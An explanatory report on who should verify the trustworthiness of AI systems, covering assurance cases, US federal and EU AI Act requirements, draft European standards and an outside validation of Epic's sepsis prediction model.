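The scores in a maturity table may come from the company that sells a system, the hospital that buys it, or an outsider with no stake in the sale. A good result is less credible if the person reporting it also chose the test and could have left out bad results. Most definitions of trustworthy AI do not specify who must check. ISO and IEC, for instance, want trustworthiness to be verifiable but do not name a verifier, so laws, contracts and regulators must name one.

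### Forms of proof

| Form | Who judges | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer or user, often with a checklist | That someone has considered each question | That the answers are true |
| Documentation | Anyone with access to the records | What the developer did, and when | That the records are complete or the tests were good |
| Internal testing | The developer's or buyer's own testers | How often the system was right on the cases they chose | How it does on cases they did not choose |
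| Assurance case | Whoever accepts the risk | How the evidence supports a claim about one use, and where it is thin | More than the underlying evidence supports |
| Independent certification | An outside body | That someone other than the developer checked the system against a standard | Anything the standard leaves out |
| Monitoring in use | The user, developer or regulator | How the system does on real cases | Anything before the first people are exposed to it |

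The table is ordered roughly from the developer's own word to outside scrutiny, but evidence lower down is not always stronger. A certificate for a company's management procedures may reveal nothing about how often its product is wrong, while an honest internal test on 5,000 patients would show that error rate.

Outsiders can't tell which of a developer's internal tests are honest. A developer might test a model at ten hospitals and find that it detects 70% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points across hospitals. If the developer publishes only the three best results, readers will see an average of about 78% and overestimate the model's performance, even though every published number is accurate.

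Documentation can expose a weak self-assessment. In April 2026 a NASA spokesperson told reporters that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails. But NASA's own inventory listed the monitoring arrangements as unfinished and showed that nobody had completed an independent review, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

### How an assurance case works

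Some reliability targets are far too strict to demonstrate by testing alone. One of the eighteen practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) designs driver-assistance software with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. By the failure-free formula, demonstrating that rate would take one car about 300 million hours of driving, or 34,000 years. Engineers who claim to meet such a target need to combine tests with other evidence, such as the system's design and the behaviour of its parts. An assurance case sets out how all this evidence supports the claim.

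It starts with a claim about a particular use and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is small enough for evidence to support directly. It also records the assumptions that join them. A hospital's case for a sepsis alert might look like this:

- **Main claim:** on this hospital's adult wards, the alert brings a nurse to at least 70% of patients with sepsis before staff would otherwise have suspected it.
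- **Supporting claim 1:** the software flags at least 80% of these patients early enough. *Evidence:* six months of running it in the background, with doctors reviewing the records afterwards.
- **Supporting claim 2:** nurses respond promptly to at least 90% of alerts. *Evidence:* timed records from two wards.
- **Supporting claim 3:** the hospital will notice if either figure falls. *Evidence:* a monthly check, and a trial in which testers deliberately made the software worse.
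- **Assumption:** nurses respond to true alerts as often as to false ones.

The first two figures give 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, just enough to support the main claim. If tired nurses respond to only 80% of alerts, the result is 64% and the claim fails even though the software has not changed, so a test of the software alone would miss the failure.

The structure also lets a reviewer challenge specific claims. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the software uses antibiotic orders as an input. If it does, it may be flagging patients whom doctors have already begun to treat, in which case the first supporting claim fails. The main weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved and gather evidence with that in mind. A hospital can reduce this bias by paying someone else to look for such objections and requiring a written answer to each.

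Even a careful case can look stronger than it is. If each of the three supporting claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%.

### What the American and European rules demand

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company may follow all or only part of it, and NIST does not check. In practice, companies that use it produce self-assessments, internal tests and documents, which become compulsory only if a customer or regulator asks for them.

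#### Minimum practices for US agencies

M-25-21, the federal memorandum on high-impact AI, goes further. OMB, the budget office that issued it, gave agencies 365 days to document a set of minimum practices for their high-impact uses and told them to safely discontinue any use that did not comply. FedScoop lists seven:

- testing before deployment
- impact assessments
- monitoring for adverse impacts
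- adequate training and assessment of staff
- fail-safes that minimise harm
- a consistent appeal process
- ways for users to give feedback

Agencies must also arrange an independent review before an official accepts the risk, but each agency sets up its own process. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices, and pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. An agency can also waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

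The deadline passed on 3 April 2026 with mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor replied to FedScoop.

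Some agencies reduced their compliance work by reclassifying AI systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system, though the agency's one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft office assistants at Oak Ridge. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's safety. But the agency that would have to meet the requirements also decides whether they apply.

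#### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside assessor, called a notified body, has a role in Annex III uses only for biometric systems. A company that makes software for ranking emergency calls, where a mistake could kill a caller, can therefore assess its own compliance.

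High-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. A manufacturer may use this option for the AI only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

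None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and set a date of 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance too costly.

Older systems are exempt for much longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. This spares companies from recertifying products that already work, but it also gives makers of mediocre products a reason not to improve them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

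#### Sandia's unfinished certification process

Sandia wants a process closer to the certification of weapon parts, in which engineers approve a component for a defined use based on specified evidence. INCOSE's *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice for a talk by David Stracuzzi, who leads the laboratory's trusted-AI initiative, describes an "effort to develop a certification process" after five years of research. The talk was also to cover the remaining research gaps. Sandia does not appear to have published a finished procedure or announced a certified AI system since. Its work on credibility and maturity levels provides some of what certification would require, but somebody still has to set the passing standard and decide who may issue certificates.

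Who decides whether a model meets a standard matters as much as who sets the standard. If a laboratory built a model, wrote the standard and awarded the certificate, no outside expert would be in a position to catch an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an executive order on the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models for a similar problem, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, because they do not depend on money from developers, while government agencies keep the final decision. It accepts that this would take extra time and resources.

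### The European draft standards

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that supply the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, can presume that it meets the Act's requirements, as the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) explains.

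#### Risk management: prEN 18228

The draft on risk management shows what this evidence might look like. A provider would have to:

1. Write a policy and set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. Identify hazards, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. Estimate each risk from the probability of harm and its severity.
4. Reduce the risks in an order of priority, and verify that each measure works.
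5. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, hazard by hazard and then overall.
6. Collect information after release and act on it.

The draft also has clauses on test plans, test reports and testing in real-world conditions. The records go into a risk management file, which an assessor could inspect.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The maker of a sepsis alert could decide that missing 40% of cases was acceptable while a competitor set the limit at 10%, and both could have complete files. Providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the 40% limit would be hard to defend if better products were on sale. But if every product on the market was poor, that comparison would do little to protect patients.

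The committee had good reason to leave the levels open, because no single number would suit every product. The criteria could still be public. A hospital that read "we accept 40% missed cases" could then object before buying the product, and before it could harm patients, who have no say.

CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for comment in May 2026. The German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the text may still change.

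#### Logging, accuracy and robustness: prEN 18229

The companion series on trustworthiness includes a draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, which also went out for comment in May 2026. Under the draft, a system should record events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events needed to monitor the system after release. For remote biometric identification, it should also record the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the match. Providers would have to keep reconsidering which events to log.

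A log records what happened but doesn't establish whether what happened was right. For a sepsis alert, useful entries would include the score, the software version, and the times when the alert appeared, a nurse opened it and a doctor ordered antibiotics. An investigator needs those times to work out whether the alert came before or after the doctor suspected sepsis, since a late alert could otherwise be mistaken for a success.

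The parts of the series that would matter most for reliability are the furthest behind. As of 2025, Part 2 was going to cover both accuracy and robustness. It now covers transparency, and DIN opened separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) only on 4 August 2026. Its project pages describe no draft of either. The accuracy part is to contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", which leaves open whether providers will have to report performance for each group of patients or test at more than one hospital. The robustness part will be useful to buyers only if it requires providers to make claims specific enough to test.

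The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists it as published and a separate standard on conformity assessment as still in development. But iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marks EN 18286 as not yet harmonised. If so, following it does not bring the legal presumption. EN 18286 also concerns how a company organises its work, so it could not by itself show that a product is accurate.

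To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final formal vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. It shortens the last stage, but cannot speed up the parts on accuracy and robustness until there is a draft of them ready for consultation.

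### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic, a US company that makes hospital records software, also sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic reported that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

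In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The researchers compared the model's scores from before the onset of sepsis with what happened, using an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

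| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged) | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Stays that would have triggered an alert | 18% (6,971 of 38,455) |
| Share of flagged stays with sepsis | 12% (843 of 6,971) |

The model missed two thirds of the cases, which is a larger problem than its false alarms. A ward that relied on the absence of an alert to rule out cases would have been badly misled. An alert that is right 12% of the time is still worth answering if a missed case does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless check. The model also added little to what staff already knew. Of the 2,552 cases, it flagged only 183 that staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

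Timing seems to explain much of the gap between the two sets of figures. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may have ordered tests and drugs that reveal the diagnosis. Hospitals buy the alert to predict sepsis, and Epic's figures could be misleading about how well it does that even if they accurately measure how well it recognises sepsis that has already begun.

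Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own data. In 2024, another Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, found that the original model did about as well as chance when they used only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. Neither study covers the revised version, which needs to be validated at each hospital that retrains it.

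#### Which rules would have required the study

NIST's framework would have recommended, but not required, something similar. It advises testing under realistic conditions and checking whether results hold beyond the training data.

M-25-21 comes closest to requiring it. The memorandum presumes that AI used for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact, and requires testing that simulates expected real-world outcomes, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. A federal veterans' hospital would now have to do such testing before using a sepsis alert. But the memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover the University of Michigan or most other American hospitals.

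The AI Act would place the burden of proof on Epic instead of the hospital. A sepsis alert would probably count as a medical device and need a notified body's approval, with the AI requirements applying from August 2028. The notified body could reject performance figures that included scores calculated after doctors had begun treatment. It might also accept a sound test that used data from hospitals unlike the one that later bought the product. A version already on the market before August 2028 could stay on sale without meeting the AI requirements, at least until its design changed.

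Sandia's criteria would have required a comparison with real data kept out of training, and a user who asked what the prediction was for would have found the timing problem. But these criteria apply to Sandia's own work.

No general rule required the Michigan study before hospitals switched the model on, and most later rules would require only part of it. The study was not especially difficult. It used less than eleven months of existing records and exposed no patient to a new risk. Each hospital could have run the model in the background first, and a vendor could make that a condition of sale.

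### Who should bear the burden of proof

Developers often object that requiring strict proof can also lead to deaths. If a sepsis alert works, patients it could have saved die during the study. Developers also argue that existing practice has rarely met the same standard, since nobody requires a hospital to prove that its doctors recognise sepsis in time. And they say that requiring proof of 99.999% reliability amounts to a ban, because the data needed for that proof will never exist.

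People who favour strict proof answer that accepting weak proof shifts the risks of uncertainty to patients, who did not agree to take part in a trial. A family whose relative died of sepsis has no access to the records that would show whether the software failed. The developer has the data, the expertise and the profit, so it can produce the evidence most cheaply.

An example with invented figures shows what each side leaves out. A hospital group thinks an alert is equally likely to save ten lives a year or to distract staff and cause some deaths. A one-year study would show which is true. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over ten years.

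| Policy | If a bad alert costs 4 lives a year | If it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Use it without a study | 30 | −25 |
| Study it first, then use it only if it works | 45 | 45 |
| Use it while studying it, and stop if it is bad | 48 | 42.5 |

As developers argue, waiting a year leads to deaths, but only three in the first column. Never finding out leads to far more. When the possible harm is modest, the best policy is to use the alert while studying it, which is roughly what a regulator allows with a well-run pilot.

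That result depends on the hospital dropping the alert if the study shows it is bad. It might not, because staff get used to a product, the vendor has a contract, and a disappointing study is easy to dispute. If there is an even chance that the hospital keeps a bad alert, the figure for the third policy in the first column falls from 48 to 39, and studying first is better. A regulator who permits early use should therefore decide in advance what result will end it and who has the power to end it.

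The burden of proof should also grow with a system's authority. Bosch and colleagues propose that trustworthiness depends on matching an AI system's authority to the arrangements that support it, since too few safeguards create danger and too many create needless friction. This is an untested hypothesis from their interviews, but it fits the sepsis case. An alert that only suggests a second look needs less proof than one that orders antibiotics, and software that runs silently in the background needs hardly any.

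For life-and-death uses, the developer should have to supply the first evidence of trustworthiness, and someone with no stake in the sale should check it. The buyer should then test the system in the setting where it will be used. This divides the work according to who can do it and leaves patients with the least to do.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

A study done before software is put into use goes out of date when the software changes. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that occasional audits cannot keep pace with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves and may exist only briefly. They want trustworthiness to be "a continuously generated signal rather than a static certificate", much as companies now monitor their cybersecurity defences continuously instead of inspecting them once a year.

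Their scheme is something like an assurance case that is updated as new evidence comes in. It links each legal duty to a claim, the claim to a risk and a policy, the policy to a control, and the control to evidence that auditors can examine. The auditors then report their findings to the people in charge. For a sepsis alert, the duty might be adequate accuracy, the claim that the alert finds 80% of cases, and the control a monthly comparison of alerts with confirmed diagnoses. If the comparison shows that the alert finds fewer than 80%, the claim no longer holds, and managers learn this without waiting for the next audit.

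The scheme converts all evidence into success or failure before combining it. An alert that finds 79% of cases is then recorded as a failure, just like one that finds 30%, though only the second is an emergency. Automated checks also tend to focus on what is easy to measure. For example, a program can check every second that logging is switched on, but not whether anyone reads the logs.

The evidence for the scheme is still slight. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks, found them too dependent on documents, and then rated their own scheme "posture-ready" on a benchmark they had designed. Their worked example maps Australian guidance to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. It shows that the scheme's parts fit together but does not show that the scheme would catch a dangerous fault.

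Continuous checking can also be slow to detect a decline. If a hospital has ten sepsis cases a month and its alert's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, staff would need about 29 cases, or three months, to have a good chance of distinguishing the drop from bad luck. In that time, the alert would miss about six more patients than it would have at 80%. Pooling results from many hospitals would reveal the drop sooner, provided they all ran the same version of the alert.

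Someone also has to supply the right answers to check the system against. A hospital usually knows within days which patients had sepsis. Analysts looking for secret weapons programmes often lack confirmed answers. Without them, a continuous signal could show only that the software was running and that nobody had changed it.
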